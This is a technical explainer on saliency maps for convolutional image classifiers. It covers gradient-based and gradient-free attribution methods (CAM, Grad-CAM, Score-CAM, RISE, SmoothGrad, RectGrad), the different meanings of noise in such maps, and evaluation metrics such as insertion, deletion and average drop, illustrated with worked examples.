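# Gradient-free feature attribution for convolutional networks and noise in saliency maps

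## Saliency maps, feature maps and the scores used to judge them

An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. A saliency map is an array that scores each location in an image by its importance to the classifier's prediction of one class, so the same photograph has different maps for "cat" and "dog". People usually view the array as a heatmap over the photograph. They use it to check, for instance, whether a network recognises cows by the animals themselves or by the grass around them.

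Saliency maps are a form of feature attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each input feature. Some methods compute the map from gradients, the derivatives of the network's output. Gradient-free methods instead run the network forwards, often many times, with part of the image hidden or some internal values switched off, and record how the output changes.

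Two papers from 2013 applied these ideas to deep convolutional networks, although gradients had already been used to explain other classifiers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) maps the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covers parts of an image and tracks how the classifier's output changes. Class activation maps followed in 2015, Grad-CAM in 2016 and the random-masking method RISE in 2018.

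### From pixels to a class score

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 rows by 224 columns with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel. A convolutional network processes this grid with filters. A filter is a small square of weights, say 3 × 3. The network places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter one step along and repeats. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, write this, for a greyscale image x and a k × k filter F, as

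A(i, j) = Σ x(i+p−1, j+q−1) · F(p, q), summed over p and q from 1 to k.

Next the network applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which sets every negative result to zero. The resulting two-dimensional grid is called a feature map, or channel, and each number in it is an activation. Suppose a filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. Over a uniform area, such as a blank wall, the products cancel and the activation is zero. Where the image changes from dark on the left to light on the right, the activation is large. The feature map thus records where in the image one visual pattern occurs, and how strongly. The network learns its filter weights during training.

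A layer has many filters, each producing a feature map, and every filter in the next layer takes all of those maps as input. Later layers can therefore combine edges into textures and parts of objects. Between some layers, max pooling shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small block. In VGG16, a widely used network, the last convolutional layer outputs 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells for a 224 × 224 image. Each cell corresponds to a 16 × 16 block of pixels, but its value depends on a wider area because the filters overlap.

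Many networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. A stack of 512 grids becomes 512 plain numbers. The final layer multiplies each of these by a weight specific to the class and adds them up, and the total is the class score, S_c for class c. A last function, the softmax, turns the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_d), summed over all classes d.

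A class's probability can rise even when its score does not, because the scores of other classes fell. Simonyan and colleagues therefore worked with the class score S_c, and Grad-CAM also starts from it. The measures of map quality at the end of this section mostly use the probability.

Two networks and two image collections recur in the experiments:

- VGG16 has thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three dense layers, in which every output depends on every input.
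- ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. It ends in 2,048 feature maps, global average pooling and a single dense layer.
- ImageNet, in its competition version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 everyday classes.
- CUB-200-2011 is a collection of bird photographs in 200 classes, where telling one class from another can depend on small details.

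In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, for example, Zhang and McMillan (2025) ran their main tests on all four combinations, using ImageNet for broad categories and CUB-200-2011 for fine-grained ones.

### The gradient map, CAM and Grad-CAM

The plain gradient map answers a local question: if this pixel changed very slightly, how fast would the class score change? Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear classifier. If the score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would be the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image it behaves approximately like a linear function, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. Since each pixel has three colour values, the map keeps the largest of the three magnitudes:

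M(i, j) = max over colours of |∂S_c / ∂x(i, j, colour)|.

One backward pass (backpropagation) computes all the derivatives by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the pixels. The resulting map has the full resolution of the image but tends to be speckled.

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works on the last feature maps instead of the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, observed that in a network with global average pooling the class score is a double sum, over channels and over locations, and that the order of the sums can be swapped. With Z cells in each feature map A_k, and w_k the final-layer weight that connects channel k to the class,

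S_c = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_k(i, j) = (1/Z) Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j) ].

The quantity in square brackets is the share of the score that comes from location (i, j). Computed for every location, it is the class activation map, and enlarging it to the size of the image gives the heatmap. Later methods mostly add a ReLU, which the original lacked:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j) ).

For example, a network might have two channels of 2 × 2 cells. Channel 1 has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), with weight 2. Channel 2 is 1 everywhere, with weight −1. The weighted sum has the rows (7, −1) and (−1, −1). Its mean is 1, which equals the class score that the network computes from the two pooled values, 2 · 1 − 1 · 1. The ReLU then sets the three negative cells to zero, so only the top left cell remains positive.

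CAM has a practical drawback. Its weights exist only if global average pooling leads straight into the output layer, which is not so in VGG16. Zhou and colleagues had to cut the dense layers out of such networks and retrain them, which in most cases cost 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the surgery by taking the weights from gradients:

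w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c / ∂A_k(i, j).

The weight of a channel is the average sensitivity of the class score to the activations in that channel. On a network that already has global average pooling, these weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor, which disappears when the map is rescaled for display. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only features that raise the class score. They reasoned that locations with negative values probably belong to other classes in the image, and without the ReLU the maps located objects less well.

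Most later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such methods and finds that most differ in how they estimate the weights, which layer they take the feature maps from and how they evaluate the result.

### What "gradient-free" excludes

A gradient-free method computes its map from forward passes and activations, without derivatives. This excludes the plain gradient map, Grad-CAM and every variant that weights channels by derivatives. It also excludes methods that hide parts of the image with a mask found by optimisation, because, as Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE*, that optimisation backpropagates error signals through the network. Zhang and McMillan's ClipGrad also uses gradients, which it filters during a search for masks to keep activations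 near their values on the unaltered image.

Under this definition, a gradient-free method may read or overwrite activations inside the network or use its weights, even if the network was trained with gradients. Black-box methods are more restricted and may use only the input and output, as RISE does. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are not black-box methods, because they need the feature maps, but they are gradient-free because they take no derivatives. The original CAM is technically gradient-free too, since it copies its weights from the last layer, though Eshghi and colleagues classify it among methods tied to one architecture.

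One reason to avoid gradients, which Pham (2023) mentions in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability*, is that companies often deploy networks in formats such as ONNX and OpenVINO, where gradients may be unavailable. Another is that the gradient can shrink towards zero even for a feature that matters. Gradient-free methods take more computation, however. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while a method that switches off channels one at a time needs a forward pass for each, which comes to 512 for the last layer of VGG16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50.

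### Four different things called noise

Papers on saliency maps often describe the maps as noisy, but "noise" can refer to at least four problems with different causes and remedies.

The oldest complaint about gradient maps is that they are speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe maps that highlight pixels that look randomly chosen to a human. They suspect that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes in the image, but they leave open the possibility that the scattered pixels are central to the network's decision. The speckle is deterministic, so running the same network on the same image again produces the same dots.

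Sampling noise, by contrast, changes from run to run. RISE multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the network gives the masked image. With a finite number of masks, some background pixels happen to be visible in more of the high-scoring images than others, so they end up too bright. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps with leftover background patches and attribute them partly to this effect. Halving the sampling error takes about four times as many masks.

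Using more masks does not remove the artefacts of masking. Masked pixels have to be replaced with something, called the reference, which is commonly zeros (black), an average value or a blurred copy of the image. The network responds to the reference as well as to what remains of the picture. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region revealed on a plain canvas, which a classifier may label "balloon" with high probability. Similarly, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) shows a ResNet-50 that labels partly masked photographs "crossword puzzle" or "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of missing squares. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) study the resulting error, which they call missingness bias, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

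Finally, a map may highlight a region that the network did not use. This is hard to prove for an ordinary network, since nobody knows in advance which regions it used. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore built a network that cannot use part of the image. They took a close relative of VGG16 and permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the lower 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps to the first dense layer. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network still reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% for an otherwise identical network without the zeroed weights.

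They then made 100 composite images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the blind strip, and measured how much of each map fell in the strip. The score was the Euclidean norm of the map inside the strip (the square root of the sum of its squared values) as a percentage of the norm of the whole map. A correct map scores 0, and a uniform one would score about 49. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7, Score-CAM 19.9 and Ablation-CAM 21.0. All three methods put less weight in the strip than a uniform map would, but the weight was still substantial, and the gradient-free methods, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, did only slightly better than Grad-CAM.

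The weighted sum causes this fault because it gives each channel a single weight for its whole grid. If a channel responds to fur, and fur in the upper part of the image raises the class score, the channel gets a high weight and the map also highlights fur in the blind strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a version of this for Grad-CAM on a small network with random weights. With more than 20 filters, the expected value of the map is positive wherever the image patch is not entirely black, even in the half that the network cannot use. HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell, scored 0.0 in the experiment, but its maps were blank over the lower 61% of the image, including areas that did influence the output.

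These errors are not necessarily visible in the map. Enlarging a 14 × 14 grid to 224 × 224 pixels by interpolation produces soft, connected blobs whatever the weights are, so a CAM heatmap looks tidy mostly because the layer behind it is coarse. A map that fits the object neatly may also be wrong. If a network recognises cars partly from the road beneath them, it is correct for the map to mark the road, and a cleaner map that marks only the car leaves out part of the cause. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the network used, as opposed to what a person finds plausible. It has to be measured, usually by changing the image and recording how the class probability responds.

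### Insertion, deletion, average drop and increase in confidence

Insertion and deletion, in the form Petsiuk and colleagues gave them, use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Divide the ranked pixels into n equal batches. Let keep(t) be the image in which the t most important batches are original and the reference fills the rest, and let cut(t) be the image in which the reference fills the t most important batches and the rest is original. With P_c for the class probability,

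Insertion = 1/(n+1) · Σ P_c(keep(t)), for t = 0, 1, …, n

Deletion = 1/(n+1) · Σ P_c(cut(t)), for t = 0, 1, …, n.

With a good map, inserting the highest-ranked pixels first raises the probability quickly, and deleting them first lowers it quickly, so a high insertion score and a low deletion score are better. Papers usually describe both scores as the area under a curve of probability against the fraction of pixels changed, which is nearly the same as the average probability across the steps.

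Insertion and deletion can use different references. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which avoids sharp edges that can lead the classifier to wrongly predict a balloon. For deletion they set pixels to zero, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, and the probability would barely change.

This example uses invented numbers and, for simplicity, one grey reference throughout. A photograph of a bird has four regions: head, body, branch and sky. The network gives the correct species a probability of 0.90 on the full image and 0.02 on an all-grey one. Map A ranks the regions head, body, branch, sky, while map B ranks them branch, head, body, sky. Each cell below lists the regions still visible and the resulting probability.

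| Step | Map A, insertion | Map A, deletion | Map B, insertion | Map B, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none: 0.02 | all: 0.90 | none: 0.02 | all: 0.90 |
| 1 | head: 0.60 | body, branch, sky: 0.40 | branch: 0.05 | head, body, sky: 0.86 |
| 2 | head, body: 0.85 | branch, sky: 0.10 | branch, head: 0.65 | body, sky: 0.34 |
| 3 | head, body, branch: 0.88 | sky: 0.03 | branch, head, body: 0.88 | sky: 0.03 |
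| 4 | all: 0.90 | none: 0.02 | all: 0.90 | none: 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Map A scores better on both insertion and deletion. Map B falls behind at steps 1 and 2 because it ranks the branch first, and adding or removing the branch barely changes the class probability. The calculation doesn't use the bird's location. If the network had learned to identify this species mainly by its perch, the probabilities would be different and map B could have scored better.

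Average drop and increase in confidence come from Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, who proposed them along with a variant of Grad-CAM that weights gradients location by location. Here the strength of the map matters as well as the order. The test multiplies the image by the map, pixel by pixel, so that unimportant areas fade towards black, and runs the network once on the result. For image i out of N, let Y_i be the class probability on the full image and O_i the probability on the faded one. Then

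Average drop = (100/N) · Σ max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i

Increase in confidence = (100/N) · (number of images with O_i > Y_i).

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as a drop of 50%. The maximum in the first formula stops gains on some images from cancelling losses on others. (*Grad-CAM++* omits the division by N from its formula, although its text describes an average; Pham gives the full formula.) A lower average drop is better, as is a higher increase in confidence, which a map can achieve by fading out distracting background.

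In the bird example, suppose each map keeps its top two regions at full strength and greys out the others. Map A keeps the head and body, and the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.85, a relative drop of 5.6%. Map B keeps the branch and head, and the probability falls to 0.65, a relative drop of 27.8%. Neither map raises the probability, so neither adds to the increase in confidence.

The scores are much worse on real images. With VGG16 on the ImageNet validation set, Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured an average drop of 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM, and the probability rose on 17.05% and 13.42% of images respectively, so both measures favoured Grad-CAM++. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the two measures disagreed. Grad-CAM++ had the smaller average drop (19.53% against 28.54%), but Grad-CAM raised the probability more often (21.43% against 18.96%). A low average drop is weak evidence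 on its own, since *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) reports drops below 0.4% for a deliberately fake map.

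## What makes gradient maps noisy

Until 2019, researchers usually explained speckle in gradient maps by the behavior of the gradient itself, which can change sharply between almost identical images or vanish where a feature has already had its full effect. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) instead attributed the noise to the forward pass. They argued that irrelevant background features pass through the network and then show up in the gradient during backpropagation. Gradient-free methods avoid the problems of derivatives but could still be affected by these features, because they use the same activations.

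### Gradients that jump or vanish

A network made of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling is piecewise linear. Its class score consists of many small linear pieces, and the derivative changes abruptly wherever two pieces meet. Suppose, to take an invented example, that the score depends on one pixel value x as

S(x) = 10 · ReLU(x − 0.50) − 10 · ReLU(x − 0.51).

This pixel can never change the score by more than 0.1, but at x = 0.505 the derivative is 10, so the pixel looks very important. At x = 0.495 and x = 0.515, the derivative is 0.

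Smilkov and colleagues found similar jumps in a real network. They moved in a straight line from a photograph to a slightly noisy copy that looked identical to a human. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

Saturation is the opposite problem. A score might rise with the amount of striped fur in the picture and then level off. At that point, a little more or less fur barely changes the score, so the derivative is near zero even though removing all the fur would ruin the prediction. Sarpong and Commey list this as a basic defect of the plain gradient map. Saturation mainly explains why important pixels are missing from a map, and doesn't directly explain why unimportant ones appear in it.

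### SmoothGrad averages the jumps away

If the derivative at one point is erratic, an average over nearby points should be more informative. SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map M for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + ε_i), with ε_i drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

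In the one-pixel example, the average slope between 0.45 and 0.55 is 1, a much better guide than 10 or 0. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. They judged the maps by eye, since they had no ground truth. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background, and they could not say why.

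Sarpong and Commey point out that, as long as the maps keep their signs, averaging the gradients over noisy images gives the same result as averaging the score over those images and then taking its gradient. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the exact gradient of a different, smoother function, which is the network's average score on noisy versions of the image. This estimate doesn't show whether the scattered pixels mattered to the original network. If the score is flat over a region wider than the noise, the average gradient is also close to zero.

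*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) measures a map's graininess by its expected frequency, which is the average spatial frequency weighted by power. For a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient map scored 0.390 (after scaling by 10,000) and SmoothGrad scored 0.286. The paper treats the difference of 0.104 as a proxy for how far SmoothGrad departs from the original network.

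They then trained the same architecture with a rounded version of the ReLU, SoftPlus(x) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βx)), in which a smaller β gives a gentler bend. With β = 0.9, the plain gradient map scored 0.202 without averaging, and SmoothGrad changed that by only 0.005. This is good evidence that sharp bends in the network cause much of the speckle. It also makes the speckle harder to dismiss as the essentially meaningless local variation that Smilkov and colleagues suspected. Mehrpanah and colleagues read it as a sign that the network relies on fine detail. If they are right, SmoothGrad hides real information about the network.

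It is still unclear whether the noise encodes real features of the network or comes from the attribution method (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, 2025). Averaging maps may also blur real structure. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), which studies weather-forecasting networks, derives that noise in the input of a convolutional network shifts the attribution map sideways, so the maps being averaged may not line up.

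### Irrelevant features on the forward pass

Kim and colleagues objected that researchers were basing remedies on causes nobody had properly tested. Their own hypothesis starts from the ReLU, which passes the gradient back through a unit only if the unit's activation is positive. A background pixel can therefore have a non-zero gradient only if it feeds positive activations in every layer up to the output. If the network switched off irrelevant features before the output, the background of the map would be blank.

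They first tested whether a gradient map can highlight something that carries no information. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, and replaced the upper left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. They then trained a convolutional network on these images. The patch did not help distinguish the classes, and test accuracy barely changed, but the gradient maps were clearly non-zero inside the patch.

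This result shows less than it seems to, because the patch was the same in every image in the version of the experiment that Kim and colleagues measured. Training therefore did not push the network to become insensitive to the patch, and changing it might have changed the score. The gradient could accurately reflect that sensitivity, even though the patch has nothing to do with the class. They also warn that the result does not make all noise irrelevant.

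Their other experiment examined the intermediate layers of an ordinary network. They used 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, and outlined the object in each with a hand-made or similar mask. They then gradually blocked activations in these layers, either on the object or on the background, and measured the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other nine, averaged over 50 random blocking orders. Blocking object activations reduced the margin much more than blocking background activations. However, the network seemed to keep background features in its feature maps about as readily as object features.

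Together, these observations fit the hypothesis that the background matters less but still gets through. The main weakness is that Kim and colleagues only inspected the feature maps visually. They left it to future work to count how often each kind of feature gets through.

### RectGrad and its problems

Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, does during the backward pass the filtering that the network failed to do during the forward pass. Let a_i be the activation of unit i and R_i the gradient that arrives at it from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes R_i on if a_i > 0. RectGrad passes it on only if

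a_i · R_i > τ,

and otherwise sends back zero. The threshold τ is a percentile of these products within each layer. Kim and colleagues mostly used the 98th, so only the top 2% of units in a layer pass anything back. At the end they multiply the result by the image and set negative values to zero.

They justify the product with a small example, f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ + b, in which only one unit may pass its gradient back.

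| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| a₂ | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| a₃ | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| a₄ | 0 | 1000 | 0 |

Selecting by activation alone would pick a₁, which adds only 3 to the score, and selecting by gradient alone would pick a₄, which is switched off and adds nothing. The product of activation and gradient is largest for a₂, the unit that raises the score most.

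RectGrad's maps were visibly cleaner and put less weight on the background. To check whether they also ranked pixels better, Kim and colleagues replaced between 10% and 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images with a constant value and retrained the network each time. ROAR ("remove and retrain") removes the pixels ranked most important, which should lower accuracy if the ranking is good. KAR ("keep and retrain") removes those ranked least important, which should have little effect. Lower scores are better on both tests here.

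| Pixel ranking | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Gradient × image | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did about as well as a random ranking, so on this test SmoothGrad's averaging made the maps look better without making them more informative. RectGrad came first on both scores, but its lead was large only on KAR.

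Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later undermined RectGrad in *When Explanations Lie*. They randomised the weights of trained networks layer by layer, starting from the output, and checked whether the maps changed. The last layers decide which class the network predicts, so a map that explains the decision has to depend on them. The maps from RectGrad and several other methods did not. Kim and colleagues had argued that RectGrad responds to the class, because its maps changed when they altered an image imperceptibly to fool the network. But such an alteration also changes activations in earlier layers, so the map can change without depending on the last layers.

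In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved that in a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough filters, rules like RectGrad's return approximately the input image. The ReLU keeps only filters whose weights point in roughly the same direction as the image. When the rule also discards negative terms in the backward pass, the remaining filters add up to something close to the image. The theorem covers only this simple network, but it suggests that RectGrad's outlines look so sharp because they partly reproduce the input image.

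RectGrad is best seen as a method of historical interest, but its failure doesn't refute the diagnosis behind it. RectGrad changes only the backward pass and leaves every activation, and therefore the prediction, unchanged.

### Smoothing the feature maps during training

Smilkov and colleagues had already noticed that training a network on noisy images makes its gradient maps cleaner. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, changed both the training and the activations. They started from adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for the tiny change to an image that most increases the network's error and then trains on the changed image. To this they added a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each feature map A with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter G, mixes the channels with a learned 1 × 1 convolution, and adds the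 result to the original:

A_new = A + Conv(G(A)).

They measured sparsity with the Gini index. Sort the absolute values of the map's d entries from smallest to largest, and let p_k be the share of the total held by the k-th. Then

Gini = 1 − 2 · Σ p_k · (d − k + 0.5)/d.

A uniform map scores 0, and one with all its weight on a single pixel scores close to 1. They measured stability with relative output stability (ROS). To compute it, they slightly altered images without changing the predicted class, divided the relative change in the map by the change in the network's class scores, and took the largest ratio. A lower ROS is better. The table below covers plain gradient maps, and each cell lists results for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order.

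| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gini | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on the two small-image datasets but hardly at all on ImageNette, and it worsened ROS on all three datasets. Smoothing only partly reversed the worsening in ROS. It more clearly improved the structural similarity between the map of an image and the map of a noisy copy. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy, by about ten percentage points on the small-image datasets and 25.5 points on ImageNette. Smoothing recovered less than half a point on the small-image datasets and lowered accuracy by another 4.2 points on ImageNette.

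Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On a five-point scale, trust in the network's classification rose from 2.02 for ordinary training to 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. The networks they trusted more make about twice as many mistakes on those datasets, so cleaner maps can evidently raise people's confidence in a worse classifier.

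### ConwayNet: a rule between neighbouring units

In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) also constrain activations, but with a fixed rule inspired by Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. They call this lateral inhibition, a term for units damping their neighbours' activity, although their rule can also increase it.

For each position, the rule takes the mean m of the eight neighbouring values in the layer's input, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Two smooth gates depend on m. Birth(m) is highest near 5/8 and Survival(m) near 3/8. If z is the unit's ordinary output, also rescaled to 0–1, the convolutional version replaces it with

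y = (1 − z) · Birth(m) + z · Survival(m).

The Birth gate applies to units that are off, and the Survival gate to units that are on. Both gates are nearly closed where the neighbourhood is empty or completely full, so the rule suppresses isolated activations and responds mostly around edges. The gates are fixed, so the network can only adapt to them during training.

Cohen and Gilmore tested a small convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and related datasets of letters, characters and clothing. With lateral inhibition, the average gradient magnitude per pixel was 4 to 14 times higher on the object than off it. But a gradient measures only sensitivity to tiny changes, and part of this sensitivity comes from lateral inhibition itself. They therefore added a check without gradients, on MNIST only. They replaced all of the digit's pixels with random noise and measured accuracy, then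 did the same with an equal number of background pixels. The table also includes their fully connected network.

| Network | Gradient per pixel, on ÷ off object | Clean accuracy | Object noised | Background noised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, lateral inhibition | about 13 | 98.8% | 60.5% | 96.3% |
| Convolutional, plain | about 3 | 99.0% | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Fully connected, lateral inhibition | about 5 | 96.5% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
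| Fully connected, plain | about 2 | 98.4% | 94.4% | 96.9% |

The convolutional network with lateral inhibition passes the check because noise on the digit does serious damage and noise on the background does almost none. The plain convolutional network shows the opposite pattern. Its gradient maps still favour the digit over the background by a factor of three, which conflicts with the result of the check. The fully connected network with lateral inhibition fails in the same way, although its maps favour the digit by a factor of five. Cohen and Gilmore traced this network's gradient entirely to the fixed gates.

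The ratio is also weak evidence because, before any training, it was already about 8 with lateral inhibition and about 12 without it. Training raised the ratio with lateral inhibition and reduced it to 3 without lateral inhibition.

When Cohen and Gilmore replaced the rule with a blurred copy of the layer's input, the network became nearly as resistant to noise, but the ratio stayed between 2 and 3. A network can therefore have smooth activations without focusing on the object, so the gains in Bhusal and colleagues' smoothing experiments need not mean that those networks ignore the background.

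It is unclear how far these findings apply to photographs. MNIST digits sit on a plain black background, where the gates are closed by design. The convolutional network's first layer depends on a single dominant background, which cluttered scenes lack. In a deeper residual network, the effect on the maps was weak for letters and could not be scored on CIFAR-10, which had no object masks.

### What remains when the gradients are gone

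The noise check computes no gradients, yet it shows that the background can strongly affect a plain network's prediction through the activations. Score-CAM avoids gradients because they can be noisy or saturate. This deals with those problems but does not remove irrelevant features already in the feature maps.

If a channel has an activation of 5 on an animal's fur and 2 on the grass behind it, a gradient-based weight of 0.6 makes its contribution to the class activation map 3 on the fur and 1.2 on the grass. If a gradient-free method gives the channel a weight of 0.3 instead, the contributions fall to 1.5 and 0.6, but the grass is still 40% as bright as the fur. Suppressing only the grass requires a method that treats locations differently, such as hiding them one by one or filtering gradients by clean activations, as ClipGrad does.

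## RISE: random masks on the image and sampling noise

RISE distinguishes between image locations by hiding them at random. It changes only the image and doesn't read or overwrite the network's activations, which makes it a useful comparison for methods that do. It needs thousands of forward passes per image, and its sampling noise depends on how many masks the user runs.

### How RISE makes a map

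For a 224 × 224 image, Petsiuk and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid in which each cell is 1 (visible) with probability p = 0.5 and otherwise 0 (hidden).
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 by bilinear interpolation, which puts gradual transitions between neighbouring cells.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, run the network and record the class probability.
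5. Repeat with new masks, 4,000 in total for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, and average the masks, weighting each by its class probability.

RISE uses a coarse grid because masking every pixel independently can act like an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes swing the prediction. A coarse grid also reduces the number of samples needed to cover the possible masks, since a 7 × 7 grid has 2^49 of them and independent pixel masking has 2^50,176. RISE also shifts the masks by a random offset, because without it the grid lines remain visible in the map even when the masks are blurred, as Sakowicz (2022) shows in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*. One set of forward passes yields maps for all classes, because the network outputs every class probability in each pass.

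### The mean prediction when a pixel is visible

Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the expected class probability over all masks that leave it visible. For an image x and a random mask M of zeros and ones,

S(i, j) = E[ P_c(x · M) | M(i, j) = 1 ].

Multiplying the probability by M(i, j) removes every mask that hides the pixel. Dividing by p, the share of masks that show it, then gives the mean over the remaining masks:

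S(i, j) = E[ P_c(x · M) · M(i, j) ] / p.

RISE estimates this expectation from N random masks:

Ŝ(i, j) = 1/(p · N) · Σ P_c(x · M_n) · M_n(i, j), for n = 1, …, N.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) accordingly lists RISE as "mean when included" in its comparison of 26 explanation methods. This description is exact only for masks of zeros and ones. After the masks are enlarged, many pixels are partly visible, and a pixel's estimate becomes a mean weighted by its visibility in each masked image.

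The bird example from the first section has four regions and therefore 16 possible masks, 12 of which already have probabilities. Let the other four probabilities be 0.32 for the body alone, 0.61 for head and sky, 0.37 for body and branch, and 0.66 for head, branch and sky. With p = 0.5, all 16 masks are equally likely, and their mean probability is 0.478.

| Region | Mean probability when visible | Difference from the overall mean |
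|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.751 | 0.274 |
| Body | 0.615 | 0.138 |
| Branch | 0.501 | 0.024 |
| Sky | 0.488 | 0.010 |

The sky scores 0.488 although the network gives the species a probability of only 0.03 when only sky is visible. Half of the masks that show the sky also show the head, which raises the sky's score. When all 16 masks are used equally often, every region's score rises by a similar amount, and rescaling the map for display removes the increase. In a small random sample, however, the sky may appear with the head more often than the branch does. Sakowicz calls this saliency misattribution and finds that it adds to the visual noise in maps with more than 100 cells.

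### Why four times the masks halve the error

Each masked image contributes one term to the estimate, P_c(x · M_n) · M_n(i, j) / p. The masks are independent, so the terms are too, and all have the same mean S and the same variance σ². The variance of a sum of N independent terms is Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N, and so

standard error of Ŝ = σ / √N.

For the sky in the bird example, σ is 0.65. The standard error is 0.065 with 100 masks, 0.033 with 400 and 0.010 with 4,000.

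Whether 0.010 is small depends on which regions are compared. The head scores 0.136 higher than the body, which at 4,000 masks is about twelve times the standard error of that difference, so practically every run will rank them correctly. The branch scores only 0.014 higher than the sky, with a standard error of 0.013, so about one run in seven would rank the sky higher.

This is why RISE finds the important parts of an image before it cleans up the background. *FreqRISE* (2024), which applies the same idea to sound recordings, reports that a small number of masks was enough to find the relevant parts of a spoken digit, but that clearing the irrelevant parts took 10,000 masks.

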